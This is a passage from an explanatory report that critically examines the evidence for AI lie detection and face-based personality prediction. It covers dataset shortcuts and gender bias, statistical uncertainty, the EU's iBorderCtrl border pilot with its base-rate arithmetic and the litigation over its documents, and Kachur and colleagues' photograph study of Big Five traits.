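Repeated tuning can also inflate a score. Researchers try many versions of a program, with different features and settings, and tend to report the best. If 20 versions guessed at random, independently of one another, the best would score about 58% on average on 121 clips and about 70% on 22 clips. Camara and colleagues set aside a fifth of the collection, about 22 clips, for choosing their settings. They then tested the five best combinations by cross-validation on the same collection, including the clips they had used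 to choose them. Many teams have also worked on these clips since 2015, and a method that scores 95% is more likely to be published than one that scores 55%.

The collection's labels are also split unevenly by gender. Mambreyan, in *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, counts 76 clips of women, 64.5% of them labelled "lie", and 45 clips of men, 26.7% of them labelled "lie". Calling every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore correctly label 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%, which is in the middle of the accuracy range that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported.

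In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, Mambreyan and Punskaya tested whether a program could exploit the imbalance. They trained a classifier to predict only the speaker's sex, then counted each predicted woman as lying and each predicted man as telling the truth. Camara and colleagues report that this method was 64.6% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the same movement measurements without the sex classifier.

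Mambreyan's summary of the project describes a similar experiment with hand-coded facial expressions. Seven standard algorithms scored between 60% and 65% when they predicted gender and used it as a proxy for lying, and between 72% and 78% when trained on the lie labels. Gender prediction accounts for much of the margin over chance but leaves around ten points unexplained. The remainder could come from real signs of lying or from speakers who appear in more than one video.

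On a dataset without the bias, results were "no better than a coin toss". Mambreyan concludes there is no evidence that AI lie detection works, a broader conclusion than this experiment can support. The summary does not give the size of the unbiased dataset. Keeping equal numbers of lies and truths for each gender in the courtroom collection would leave only 78 clips, too few to rule out a modest signal. The gender imbalance may depend heavily on one speaker, who has 21 clips. This speaker must be a woman, because the 35 men share 45 clips and so none of them can have more than 11.

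### The uncertainty of a score on 121 clips

Even a program that used none of these shortcuts would have an uncertain score on such a small collection. If a program labels a proportion *p* of *n* independent clips correctly, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an accuracy of 75% on 121 clips, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true accuracy of 67% to 83%. But clips of the same person are not independent. If a program misreads someone's habitual frown as a sign of lying, it will probably make the same mistake in each of that person's clips. Treating speakers as the independent units, and using the highest published count of 58, gives a margin of about 11 points. The range is then 64% to 86%, and its lower end is below the 68% accuracy achievable from gender alone.

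The margin of 11 points assumes that each speaker counts equally, which is generous when one of them supplies a fifth of the clips. In the worst case, a program gets all of a speaker's clips right or all of them wrong. The equivalent number of independent clips is then

*n* (effective) = (total clips)² ÷ sum of (clips per speaker)²

Camara and colleagues report an average of 2.2 clips per speaker with a standard deviation of 3.5. If a program were either right on all of a speaker's clips or wrong on all of them, the 110 clips would be worth only about 14 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 23 points. Programs are rarely so consistent, so the true margin is presumably between this and the margin for 110 independent clips. In either case, the collection cannot show that a method with 78% accuracy is better than one with 72%.

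### Training on one collection and testing on another

A cross-dataset test removes the advantage of recognising people, because the test recordings show different speakers in different rooms. It also makes gender less useful, unless the same imbalance happens to exist in both collections. Researchers have four other public collections to work with:

- **Bag-of-Lies** has 325 laboratory recordings of 35 people, who described images and chose for each one whether to lie. Half the recordings are lies.
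- **MU3D**, the Miami collection described earlier, has 320 videos, and Black and White men and women appear in equal numbers.
- **Box of Lies** comes from a game on an American talk show, in which a celebrity describes a hidden object. It has the heavy majority of lies noted earlier, partly because, as Camara and colleagues point out, the original labels count segments of unclear truthfulness as deceptive.
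- **DOLOS** has 1,675 clips of 213 public figures telling stories about themselves on a British comedy show. About 54% are lies.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, ran the most systematic test, using the courtroom clips and all of these collections except DOLOS. They trained models on one, two or three collections and tested them on another, using face images, facial behaviour, voice and combinations of these. The best average accuracy was 58.58% when training on a single collection and 59.13% when training on several. A method designed to find patterns common to all the training collections raised it to 59.69%. Their detailed results also include a higher average, 60.78%.

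These averages probably slightly overestimate the accuracy to expect elsewhere. The 60.78% is the best result from 72 combinations of inputs, fusion methods and training procedures. The averages also include tests on Box of Lies, where 36 of the 65 original rounds are lies, so a program that always answered "lie" would get 55% of the rounds right.

Some individual results look much better. One model, trained on the voices in Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, labelled 69% of the courtroom clips correctly. Its training data did not include the courtroom speakers, so it could not have recognised them. But with the same training procedure, accuracy on this test ranged from 44% to 69% depending on the inputs used. The gender imbalance could also have helped, since a model that happened to label women's voices as deceptive more often would do well on the courtroom clips for that reason alone.

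Public competitions have produced similar figures, with one exception. In the 2025 challenge, the top three teams scored 62.4%, 60.4% and 58.9%. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe the next round, in which the best of 18 teams reached 71.35%. This result is the strongest evidence so far that some signs of lying carry over between settings. The winning program converted measurements of facial movement and emotion into short written descriptions, had a language model analyse them, and combined the analysis with other visual and audio information. Zhu and colleagues do not say which recordings they used for the final ranking, so it is hard to judge how much those recordings differed from the training data.

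The runner-up was 57.62% accurate, but its F1 score was only 7.69 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of targets it finds, and a score this low means that the model almost never identified the target class. Together, the two figures imply that correct alarms made up less than 2% of all items, so the model was at most two percentage points more accurate than one that never raised an alarm.

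Defenders of courtroom lie detection can object that cross-dataset tests are too harsh, because a celebrity bluffing on a comedy show may look nothing like a defendant facing prison. The leakage hypothesis also predicts a difference. If there is one, a model could fail to transfer between the two settings even though serious lies have signs of their own. Camara and colleagues tested this distinction directly and found, oddly, that a network trained on Box of Lies was more accurate on the courtroom clips than on Box of Lies itself. A better test would use a second courtroom collection with new speakers and independently verified statements. Cross-dataset figures are still more relevant to a system sold to border agencies or employers, because travellers and applicants will differ from the training speakers in much the same ways as speakers in another dataset do.

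### Multimodal language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tried multimodal language models, which take images, video or audio as well as text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested several general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, with either no labelled examples or two to ten. Researchers have since adapted such models to lie detection and trained them to explain their answers.

In *DecepGPT*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report 87.82% accuracy on the courtroom clips, but they do not state how they divided the clips between training and testing. An earlier system in their comparison scored 86.70%, a difference of about one clip in 121. On the larger collections, DecepGPT's accuracy was between 61% and 73%.

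Huang and colleagues also tested the model on datasets it had not trained on, excluding the courtroom clips. It averaged 60.11%, compared with 51.94% without their two additions, which they designed to steady its use of small datasets and to balance sight and sound. The additions seem to help, but the model without them was barely better than guessing. Three months later, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on a similar model in *DeceptionX* and obtained 57.04%.

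| Test collection | DecepGPT, trained on the same collection | DecepGPT, trained on the other two | DeceptionX, trained on the same collection | DeceptionX, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 73.2% | 63.5% | 70.1% | 58.4% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 63.5% | 59.6% | 61.4% | 56.3% |
| MU3D | 61.3% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 56.4% |
| Average | 66.0% | 60.1% | 64.0% | 57.0% |

MU3D rules out the simplest shortcuts, such as recognizing the speaker, because everyone in it lies half the time. Both models still score about 61% when they train on it, which suggests a weak signal in the picture or the sound.

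General-purpose models without special training do worse on the laboratory collections. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 62% on DOLOS, 53% on Bag-of-Lies and 52% on MU3D. Its higher score on DOLOS may have little to do with the speakers' behaviour. They are celebrities telling far-fetched stories on broadcast television, so the model might be judging how plausible the story is, or the episode might have been in its training data. Neither paper tests these possibilities. Google and other companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

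Scores for the same model also depend on how researchers run it. GPT-4o scored 66% on DOLOS when Huang and colleagues gave it only video, and 60% when Zhang and colleagues gave it video and sound.

Huang and colleagues built another test from *To Tell the Truth*, a game show in which three contestants claim the same identity and two of them are lying. They collected 1,695 clips from versions made in the United States, Germany, Vietnam and Bulgaria. DecepGPT scored between 61% and 65% when trained and tested on clips from a single country. The researchers take this as evidence that the model picks up signs of deception specific to each culture. But two thirds of the clips from each country are lies. Unless the researchers rebalanced the test clips, which they do not mention, a program that always answered "lie" would score 67% and beat DecepGPT in all four countries.

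### Face, voice and words

Most of these systems use sound as well as pictures, so their accuracy doesn't show how well lies can be detected from the face alone. Guo and colleagues tested the inputs separately on the courtroom clips. Voice scored 75.8%, images of the face 70.1%, and a combination of action units, gaze and estimated emotion 62.9%. Combining all three gave 70.5%, so adding facial data to the voice lowered the score.

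Accuracy may have been higher with facial images than with lists of muscle movements because the program used shortcuts, such as recognising people. An image shows who the person is, along with their sex, hair and the lighting, most of which a list of movements leaves out. With so few clips, however, the seven-point difference could also be chance. Voices also reveal sex and identity, and the acoustics of a recording may reveal which courtroom it comes from, so the 75.8% may partly reflect shortcuts too.

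Across collections, the order changes and the differences nearly disappear. Among models trained on a single collection, facial behaviour averaged 55.4%, images of the face about 55% and voice about 53.5%. Combining the two kinds of facial information raised the average to 58.1%, and adding the voice raised it to 58.6%. The face did at least as well as the voice, but only five to eight points better than chance, even before allowing for the choice of the best among several methods.

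Words may contribute more in some systems. In *Dynamic Emotion and Personality Profiling for Multimodal Deception Detection*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined video, voice and transcripts and reached 66.63%. Their main comparison includes results only for the three inputs together, so it doesn't show how well the program would do from video alone.

Their study also tested whether labeling the speaker's emotions and personality separately for each clip helps. Language models wrote most of these labels. In a pilot with 200 clips, the number judged correctly rose from 32 to 141 as the labels became more detailed. A coin toss would get about 100 right, so the starting figure of 32 is hard to explain. In the main experiment, the new labels raised accuracy from 64.66% to 65.72%.

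### Written explanations

DecepGPT and DeceptionX write a short report before giving their answer. The report might mention an averted gaze and a strained voice, and conclude that the speaker is lying. Huang and colleagues argue that investigators need such reports to check a decision. This is an advantage over a bare label, because an investigator can discard a report that mentions an averted gaze if the video shows the speaker looking straight ahead. Huang and colleagues describe one failure in which the report contained cues that were absent from the video or contradicted by it.

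But confirming that the speaker looked away does not show that looking away is a sign of lying. The models learned that connection from reports written largely by other language models. For DecepGPT, GPT-4o described the visual cues and wrote the reasoning, and human annotators corrected the result. Because each training report had to end with the right label, a report on a liar who looked away will tend to present the averted gaze as suspicious, whether or not liars look away more often than other people. The two annotators agreed well with each other, but they were checking the descriptions and the logic, not whether the cues distinguish liars from truth-tellers.

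The measures of report quality have the same limitation. GPT-4o helped write the reference reports and then graded DecepGPT's reports against them. Zhang and colleagues used a different program to measure how closely the cues DeceptionX listed matched the reference descriptions. The match scored about 79 out of 100 on both Bag-of-Lies and MU3D, but only about 61% of the model's judgements were correct. Learning to describe behaviour in the expected way did not make the model much better at identifying liars.

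The model may also be unable to detect some of the evidence in these reports. Huang and colleagues give microexpressions as an example of what an investigator would want to see, but DecepGPT receives eight frames from each video, which is one every three and a half seconds in a 28-second courtroom clip. A microexpression lasting a fifth of a second would have about a 6% chance of appearing in one of them, and a single frame could not show how brief it was.

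To find out whether a cue distinguishes lies from truths, researchers would have to count how often it occurs in each, using coders who do not know which statements are lies, and then repeat the count with new speakers. They could test whether the model relies on the cue by editing it out of the video and checking whether the model's answer changes.

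## iBorderCtrl: an automated lie detector for Europe's borders

Between September 2016 and August 2019, the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project to speed up checks on non-EU citizens crossing its land borders. The system included a lie detector that analysed webcam video. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, lists 13 partners in its profile *iBorderCtrl*. They include universities, security companies and the police or border forces of Hungary, Poland and Latvia. Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University supplied the lie detector, which they had tested on 32 people before the border pilots.

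### From the webcam to the border guard

Travellers would register online before their journey, upload their documents and answer questions from a computer-generated border guard in uniform. A reporter who tried the system described the next steps in The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). The traveller received a QR code, which a guard scanned at the border. The guard also took fingerprints and compared the traveller's face with the passport. The guard's tablet displayed a score out of 100. The more answers the software judged false, the higher the traveller's risk category.

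The result also fed into a wider risk assessment, along with document and identity checks. Low-risk travellers would have only a short check at the border, while guards would examine higher-risk travellers more thoroughly.

The developers also wanted the avatar to change its manner after each answer, becoming more sceptical when the software judged the answer deceptive. This could make an early mistake worse, because an honest traveller whom the software misjudged might look more nervous under more sceptical questioning.

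### How Silent Talker scores a face

The lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, a patented system that the Manchester group had described in 2006. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) explains how it worked in iBorderCtrl. Small neural networks find the face and eyes in each frame of video. Others classify the state of facial features, for example whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The program summarises the results for each second of video (30 frames) as a list of 38 numbers. A final network converts each list into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).

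The score for an answer is the average over its *n* usable seconds:

*D* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ *n*

The program classified an answer as deceptive if its scores averaged 0.05 or more and as truthful if they averaged −0.05 or less. It left anything in between unclassified. For example, an answer whose four seconds scored 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 would average 0.1 and be classified as deceptive. The program used the same cut-offs whether an answer had one usable second or twenty.

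O'Shea and colleagues call the movements microgestures and distinguish them from microexpressions. A microgesture can be as slight as an eye going from open to half closed, and it need not express an emotion. This distinction partly answers an objection in *The politics of deceptive borders*, where Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) point out that researchers typically film microexpressions at 200 frames per second. At 30 frames per second, the briefest microexpressions would fill about one frame, but a camera at that speed can record many blinks and head movements.

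Some psychologists say that no facial movement reliably reveals a lie. The developers reply that Silent Talker combines dozens of movements. Its accuracy therefore depends on the examples it learned from, and even its early accuracy is unclear. O'Shea and colleagues cite the 2006 paper for accuracies of 74% to 87%, while Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, cite it for 63% to 70%.

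### The test on 32 people

In the 2018 study, 17 people played deceptive travellers and 15 played truthful ones. All packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions, such as "What is in your case?" The avatar was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a researcher behind the scenes chose when to play each question.

The truthful participants used their own names and described a real friend or relative. The deceptive participants received a false identity, a short life story and an invented relative. An accomplice then hid a forbidden item in their perfume box: seeds, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube that supposedly contained an infectious agent. Some of those with the test tube also watched a video about turning such agents into weapons, which the researchers hoped would raise the emotional stakes.

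The two groups therefore differed in more than honesty, because the deceptive participants had to recall a biography they had just learned, while the others only had to remember their own names. A network could separate the groups by detecting the effort of recall. It might then judge an honest traveller deceptive for trying to remember a hotel address, or miss a smuggler travelling under their real name, who could answer most of the 13 questions truthfully.

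O'Shea and colleagues first divided the one-second samples at random, so the same people appeared in training and testing, and the best network classified about 97% correctly. They then held out one truthful and one deceptive participant, trained on the other 30 people, and repeated this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. Accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful participants and 73.66% for deceptive ones. The drop of 22 percentage points shows how much testing on people seen in training can inflate accuracy, a problem suspected in the Suen study and some of the courtroom results.

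The lower figures are the relevant ones for a border, but they are very uncertain. Accuracy for individual participants ranged from 10% to 100%. Even if the nine pairs contained 18 different people, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik argue that the network probably overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of its training data. There were 86,586 one-second samples, but each network was trained on only 30 people.

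The system may have used gender as a shortcut, as a classifier could with the courtroom clips. According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the participant's gender was one of the 38 inputs. Women made up seven of the 17 deceptive participants but only three of the 15 truthful ones. The imbalance was greater in the nine test pairs, where women made up five of the deceptive participants and only one of the truthful ones. Calling every woman deceptive and every man truthful would have been right in 13 of these 18 cases, or 72%.

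The individual results fit that pattern. Accuracy averaged 87% for deceptive women and 57% for deceptive men. It was 80% for truthful men and 38% for the one truthful woman. With so few people, this could be chance, but the study still cannot show that the network learned much about lying beyond the difference in gender. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged that the gender imbalance might have affected the network's performance.

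### Later studies by the same group

In a later study of gender, *Automated Deception Detection of Males and Females From Non-Verbal Facial Micro-Gestures* (Crocket, Oshea and Khan, 2020), the group found that classifiers trained on one gender worked better for that gender than classifiers trained on both. A classifier trained and tested only on men cannot use gender as a shortcut, so the result is some evidence that the movements themselves carry information. However, the study used 86,584 one-second samples, two fewer than in 2018. If these were the same recordings, the classifier for women was trained on at most ten people.

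In a later, larger study, *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) recorded 100 people in a similar role-play, half of them deceptive. They trained each classifier on 80 people and tested it on the other 20, repeating this ten times. The best method classified 78% of the one-second samples correctly, including 72% of the deceptive samples and 84% of the truthful ones. Gender explains little of this accuracy, because calling all women deceptive and all men truthful would be right for only 54 of the 100 participants.

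This is considerably better evidence that the software can distinguish the two groups than the 2018 study provided. But the deceptive participants again had to answer from an invented profile, so the software may still have been detecting recall rather than deception. Each person was also either truthful or deceptive for the whole interview. Having everyone do both, as in the Miami collection, would help to separate the effects of lying from differences between people.

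Khan and colleagues concluded that eye movements were the most informative signs. Their ranking doesn't establish this, because it came from principal component analysis, which finds the measurements that account for most of the variation in the data without taking into account whether a sample is truthful or deceptive. A high rank shows that people's eye movements varied, but not that they were related to lying. Removing the 12 lowest-ranked measurements left accuracy almost unchanged, which shows only that those measurements were unnecessary to the classifiers.

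The researchers also argued that the discouraging reviews in psychology concern human judges, while their software classifies individuals from many movements at once. Bond and DePaulo's review does concern human judges, but the *Cues to Deception* analysis compared the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers directly and found mostly weak differences or none.

### What a flag would mean at the border

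This version of the earlier base-rate example uses figures closer to iBorderCtrl's. Suppose the lie detector is right 75% of the time, both for liars and for honest travellers, and one traveller in 1,000 lies. For every 1,000 travellers, it would flag an average of 0.75 liars and about 250 of the 999 honest travellers, so only about 0.3% of the people it flags would be lying.

In general, if *b* is the share of travellers who lie, *s* the share of liars flagged and *f* the share of honest travellers flagged, then

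share of flagged travellers who are lying = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For one liar in 1,000, this gives

(0.001 × 0.75) ÷ (0.001 × 0.75 + 0.999 × 0.25) = 0.00075 ÷ 0.2505 ≈ 0.003

The result depends heavily on how many travellers lie:

| Share of travellers who lie | Liars flagged per 1,000 travellers | Honest travellers flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged travellers who are lying |
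|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 | 249.75 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 37.5 | 237.5 | 13.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 1 in 4 | 187.5 | 187.5 | 50% |

If 10% of travellers lie, three in four flagged travellers are still honest. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik made the same calculation with the exact rates from the 2018 study and got nearly identical results. They could not tell from the public documents how many travellers the project expected to lie.

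Crockett said she was quite confident of improving the system's accuracy and "bringing it up to the 85% level", according to The Mancunion's *Lie detectors*. If one traveller in 1,000 lied, an 85% accurate system would still be wrong about more than 99% of the people it flagged. For half of the flagged travellers to be liars, a system that caught 75% of liars could flag no more than about one honest traveller in 1,300.

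All these figures assume the system would be as accurate at a border as it was in the role-play. Lie detectors usually score below 65% when tested on a new collection of recordings, so the system could well perform worse there.

### The defence that a human decides

The developers describe iBorderCtrl as a "human in the loop" system, in which the software gives a risk score and border guards make the final decision. Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?* repeats this description. On this view, an honest traveller who is wrongly flagged only has to answer a few more questions.

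This defence has some merit. If one traveller in 1,000 is lying, a flagged traveller is about three times as likely to be lying as a traveller chosen at random. If guards have time to question only a quarter of travellers, they would catch more liars by questioning those the system flags than by choosing at random. Doctors use screening tests in this way, accepting many false alarms because a more accurate test follows.

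The second test at a border is sometimes very good, such as opening a suitcase to look for drugs. But if the doubt is about why someone is travelling, the guard may have to rely on their own impression. If the guard's judgement were 54% accurate, the average for untrained people, a second suspicious verdict would raise the probability of a lie only from 0.30% to 0.35%. Guards may also trust the score too much. Minkin and Brandner warn that the perceived authority of automated results can lead experts to make wrong decisions.

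Further questioning also takes time, which the project was supposed to save. At a crossing with 10,000 travellers a day, a system with these error rates would send about 2,500 people for extra checks. At five minutes each, the checks would take more than 200 hours of guards' combined time a day. A stricter threshold for flagging travellers would reduce the number of checks but let more liars through.

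The burden might also fall repeatedly on the same people, because the network will probably misclassify a person's habits in the same way at every crossing. In the 2018 test, the network's accuracy was 50% for two of the nine truthful participants and 38% for another.

Khan and colleagues add that the prototype's risk assessment gave little weight to immature tools and ignored results from poor-quality data. Giving the lie detector little weight would reduce the harm from its mistakes, but also the security benefit of its correct answers.

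### What happened in the pilots

The Intercept's reporter tried the system at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian police officer said the result suggested further checks, although nobody carried them out. The system did not normally show travellers their results, and she obtained hers only through a data access request.

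This result is what one would expect from the laboratory study, though one person's experience cannot establish an error rate. If the software misjudges 24.45% of honest answers, it will judge about four of an honest traveller's 16 answers to be lies, on average. If the errors were independent, 99% of honest travellers would have at least one answer judged false. The share of honest travellers placed in a higher risk category therefore depends heavily on how many answers must be judged false to trigger it.

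In *Parliamentary question*, a written answer on behalf of the European Commission, Johansson (2020) stated that, according to the project, the trials had involved only the project's own staff. She added that iBorderCtrl "did not envisage the piloting or deployment of an actually working system". This is hard to reconcile with the reporter's account, unless the project treated the reporter's visit as separate from the trials.

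It also conflicts with the project's own descriptions. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the summary on the EU's research website, refers to "extensive piloting tests" in three countries. In iBorderCtrl's *D7.3 Dissemination and communication plan* (2017), the partners planned pilot trials with end users "maximising market penetration". AlgorithmWatch quotes another project document that describes the aim as moving "onto real products on the market". The partners clearly hoped the project would lead to a product, though the Commission could fairly say that research projects often don't.

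According to the CORDIS summary, the work "validated the basic concept" and produced promising results for individual modules. The summary gives no accuracy figure for the lie detector, and Minkin and Brandner wrote in 2024 that the results of the border tests were still not public, so nobody outside the project can check whether the 75% figure held with real border equipment or whether errors were more common for some groups than for others.

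### The court case over the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents and went to court in 2019 to obtain them. In December 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the public could see the parts of the documents that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of lie-detection technology in general. But the court let the agency withhold information about iBorderCtrl's technology to protect commercial interests. Breyer said the withheld information covered the system's false positives, the risk of discrimination and the measures to reduce that risk.

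Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice ruled on 7 September 2023, according to the law firm De Bandt's *Breyer Case*. The court left the redactions in place, but Patrick Breyer's *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* describes three principles in the judgment that could help with later requests: a project's results are not automatically trade secrets, only the tools and technologies it develops can be withheld on that ground, and the public can seek access while a project is still running.

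Breyer published about 45 partly redacted documents. AlgorithmWatch later repeated his request and obtained several more, which were heavily redacted. It reports that a 2017 document described a lobbying effort to change EU law so that the project's technologies could be used legally.

### AVATAR and other border systems

iBorderCtrl was not the first automated interviewer to reach a border. AVATAR, which researchers at the University of Arizona developed, also uses an animated agent to question travellers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe it as a lie detector based on eye-tracking, so its results would not directly show whether facial movements reveal lies. Researchers tested it on the southern US border, and Frontex, the EU's border agency, sponsored a pilot in Romania in 2014.

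In a 2010 laboratory study, the AVATAR team randomly assigned 164 people to be guilty or innocent of a mock crime. It offered $50 bonuses to participants whom professional interviewers believed, which gave them more reason to be convincing than role-play alone. But the researchers excluded 18% of the participants for confessing or failing to complete their tasks. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found little public information about the outcomes of the border pilots or of a 2011 British trial in which the UK Border Agency tested combined facial and thermal analysis at an immigration desk.

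Some of iBorderCtrl's ideas continued in TRESSPASS, another EU-funded project. AlgorithmWatch describes a module that analyses video interviews for smiles, blinks, hand movements and other possible signs of insincerity or nervousness, and uses them to help determine a traveller's risk level.

In 2024, Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* relayed a newspaper report that iBorderCtrl or similar software could become part of two new EU systems, the Entry/Exit System and the travel authorisation system ETIAS. According to CORDIS, iBorderCtrl already has many of the features planned for both. But iBorderCtrl also included online registration and biometric checks, so the overlap does not mean that either system would include a lie detector. Minkin and Brandner wrote the same year that nobody knew whether or in what form the EU would deploy iBorderCtrl.

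## Predicting questionnaire scores from photographs

A personality trait lasts for years, so if it shows in the face, one ordinary photograph might be enough to measure it. Alexander Kachur and four colleagues tested this idea on 12,447 volunteers in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). Scores from their neural networks had an average correlation of .243 with the volunteers' answers to a personality questionnaire. In a sample this large, that correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the photographs differed in much more than the shape of the faces, so it may partly reflect those other differences.

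### The volunteers and the two networks

Kachur and colleagues recruited Russian speakers through advertisements on social networks and offered them a free personality report instead of payment. Participants answered a 75-item Big Five questionnaire on a website or in an app and uploaded several photographs of themselves. The researchers asked them to look directly at the camera with a neutral expression, in good lighting and without makeup.

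The final dataset included about half of the 25,202 participants. The researchers removed questionnaires that were incomplete or looked careless, which left 18,804. They then removed pictures of celebrities, edited pictures, covered faces, emotional expressions and heads turned too far to one side, which left about a third of the people with a valid questionnaire without a usable photograph. The filters were sensible, but an employer who wanted to score every applicant would also have to score the people who don't follow instructions.

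The software converted each picture to greyscale, cropped it to the face and lined up the eyes. The first network then reduced the face to 128 numbers. The researchers had trained it to tell people apart, using about two million photographs from the web, so that two pictures of the same person would give similar numbers. The second network turned those numbers into trait scores. It had separate versions for men and women, so it could not use gender as a shortcut, which was possible with the courtroom clips.

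The researchers held back 505 men and 740 women for the test and averaged the predicted scores across each person's photographs. They divided the data by person, which avoids the problem suspected in the Suen study. The photographs are not public because the participants had not agreed to publication. Kachur and Davydov (2019), in *Face Shape and Personality*, released the predicted and self-reported scores for the test group, so outsiders can check the correlations but cannot find out what in the photographs produced them.

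Three of the five researchers, including the two who designed and trained the networks, worked for BestFitMe, the London company that supplied the data. The paper and its supplement disclose this. The paper also proposes uses such as product recommendations and matching people with partners. The company's involvement makes an independent replication more valuable, though it is not evidence of an error.

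The scores were fairly stable from one photograph to another. Between 79% and 88% of their variance, depending on the trait, came from differences between people, and the rest from differences between pictures of the same person. This stability doesn't show that the networks had found something permanent in the face. The first network was designed to give similar numbers for the same person, so any score calculated from them would be stable, even a meaningless one. Some participants may also have taken all their pictures in the same room on the same day.

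### What a correlation of .243 means

| Trait | Men: correlation | Men: pairs ranked correctly | Women: correlation | Women: pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .360 | 62% | .335 | 61% |
| Neuroticism | .210 | 57% | .284 | 59% |
| Extraversion | .187 | 56% | .266 | 59% |
| Agreeableness | .214 | 57% | .238 | 58% |
| Openness | .189 | 56% | .137 | 54% |

All ten correlations were above zero by more than their margins of error. The average correlation was .243, so the predictions account for about 6% (.243 squared) of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. The best result was for conscientiousness in men, where they account for 13%.

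The percentages in the table answer a more intuitive question. If someone picks two people at random, how often does the network correctly say which of them scored higher on the questionnaire? It is right whenever the difference between their predicted scores has the same sign as the difference between their real scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the probability of this is

share of pairs in the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

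where the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = .243, the arcsine is .245, and the formula gives 58%. Kachur and colleagues quote the same figure, against 50% for guessing.

The researchers point out that a weak correlation can be worth money to someone who makes many decisions. If a company scores a large pool of people on a trait with *r* = .243 and keeps the top tenth, those people will average about 0.43 standard deviations above the mean on the questionnaire. That might satisfy an advertiser, but about a third of the people kept would be below average on the trait, and many of those rejected would be well above average.

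The paper also reports prediction errors, and these look worse than the correlations. If both the real and predicted scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average squared difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2*r*. The typical error (the root mean square error) is therefore

error = √(2(1 − *r*))

For conscientiousness in men, this gives √(2 × 0.64) = 1.13 standard deviations, which matches the reported figure. Kachur and colleagues compare this error with one of about 1.42 for randomly generated scores. They do not compare it with the error from guessing the average for everyone, which is 1.0 and therefore lower than their network's error on every trait.

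The network's scores do contain some information, but they are too spread out. They vary as widely as the real scores while following them only loosely, so the extreme predictions are usually far too extreme. Multiplying each prediction by *r* would pull it towards the average and reduce the error to

error after rescaling = √(1 − *r*²)

This is 0.93 for *r* = .36 and 0.97 for *r* = .243, slightly better than guessing the average. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, give a real example of properly scaled predictions. When they predicted political orientation from age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation was .23 and the error was 0.973, which matches the formula.

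If the network's predictions for a trait correlate with questionnaire scores at *r* = .243 and it places a person two standard deviations above average, the best estimate of that person's questionnaire score is only about half a standard deviation above average. That estimate could easily be wrong by one standard deviation in either direction.

Kachur and colleagues argue that their network does better than an average stranger who meets the person face to face. They cite an earlier meta-analysis in which self-reports correlated with strangers' ratings at −.01 to .29, depending on the trait, and with ratings by close relatives or colleagues at .30 to .49. The network's correlation of .243 is near the top of the strangers' range. However, nobody rated the photographs in this study, so they are comparing different groups of people who answered different questionnaires. *Meta-accuracy of personality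 impressions* reports that studies of how well people judge the Big Five from photographs have given inconsistent results.

The five predicted scores are also related to one another differently from the real ones. In men, agreeableness and openness had a weak positive correlation on the questionnaire (*r* = .20) but a negative one in the network's predictions (*r* = −.32). The correlation also changed sign for women. A predicted profile therefore gives a false picture of which traits go together. This doesn't prove that the scores measure something else, because the visible part of a trait could have different relations from the trait as a whole. Kachur and colleagues found that the predicted scores were generally more strongly correlated with one another than the real ones, and suggest that consistent differences in picture quality might be the reason.

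### Four proposed causes and a simpler one

Why would a face have anything to do with conscientiousness? Kachur and colleagues offer four possible explanations.

The first is genetic. Genes shape the face and account for roughly 30% to 60% of the variation in Big Five traits. But these figures do not show that the same genes affect both, because two characteristics can be heritable without sharing any genes.

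Hormones are another possible link between personality and the face. Testosterone influences the growth of facial bones and may also influence competitiveness and dominance. Research on this idea has most often used the ratio of facial width to height. Kosinski (2017), in *Facial Width-to-Height Ratio Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, measured this ratio in the profile pictures of 1,692 people who had completed a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. It did not predict their answers. Hormones could still link personality to some other part of the face.

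A third possibility is that other people's reactions to a person's face shape that person's personality, as *Internalized impressions* proposes for people who look untrustworthy. The correlation would then be real, but it would depend on how a particular society treats different faces.

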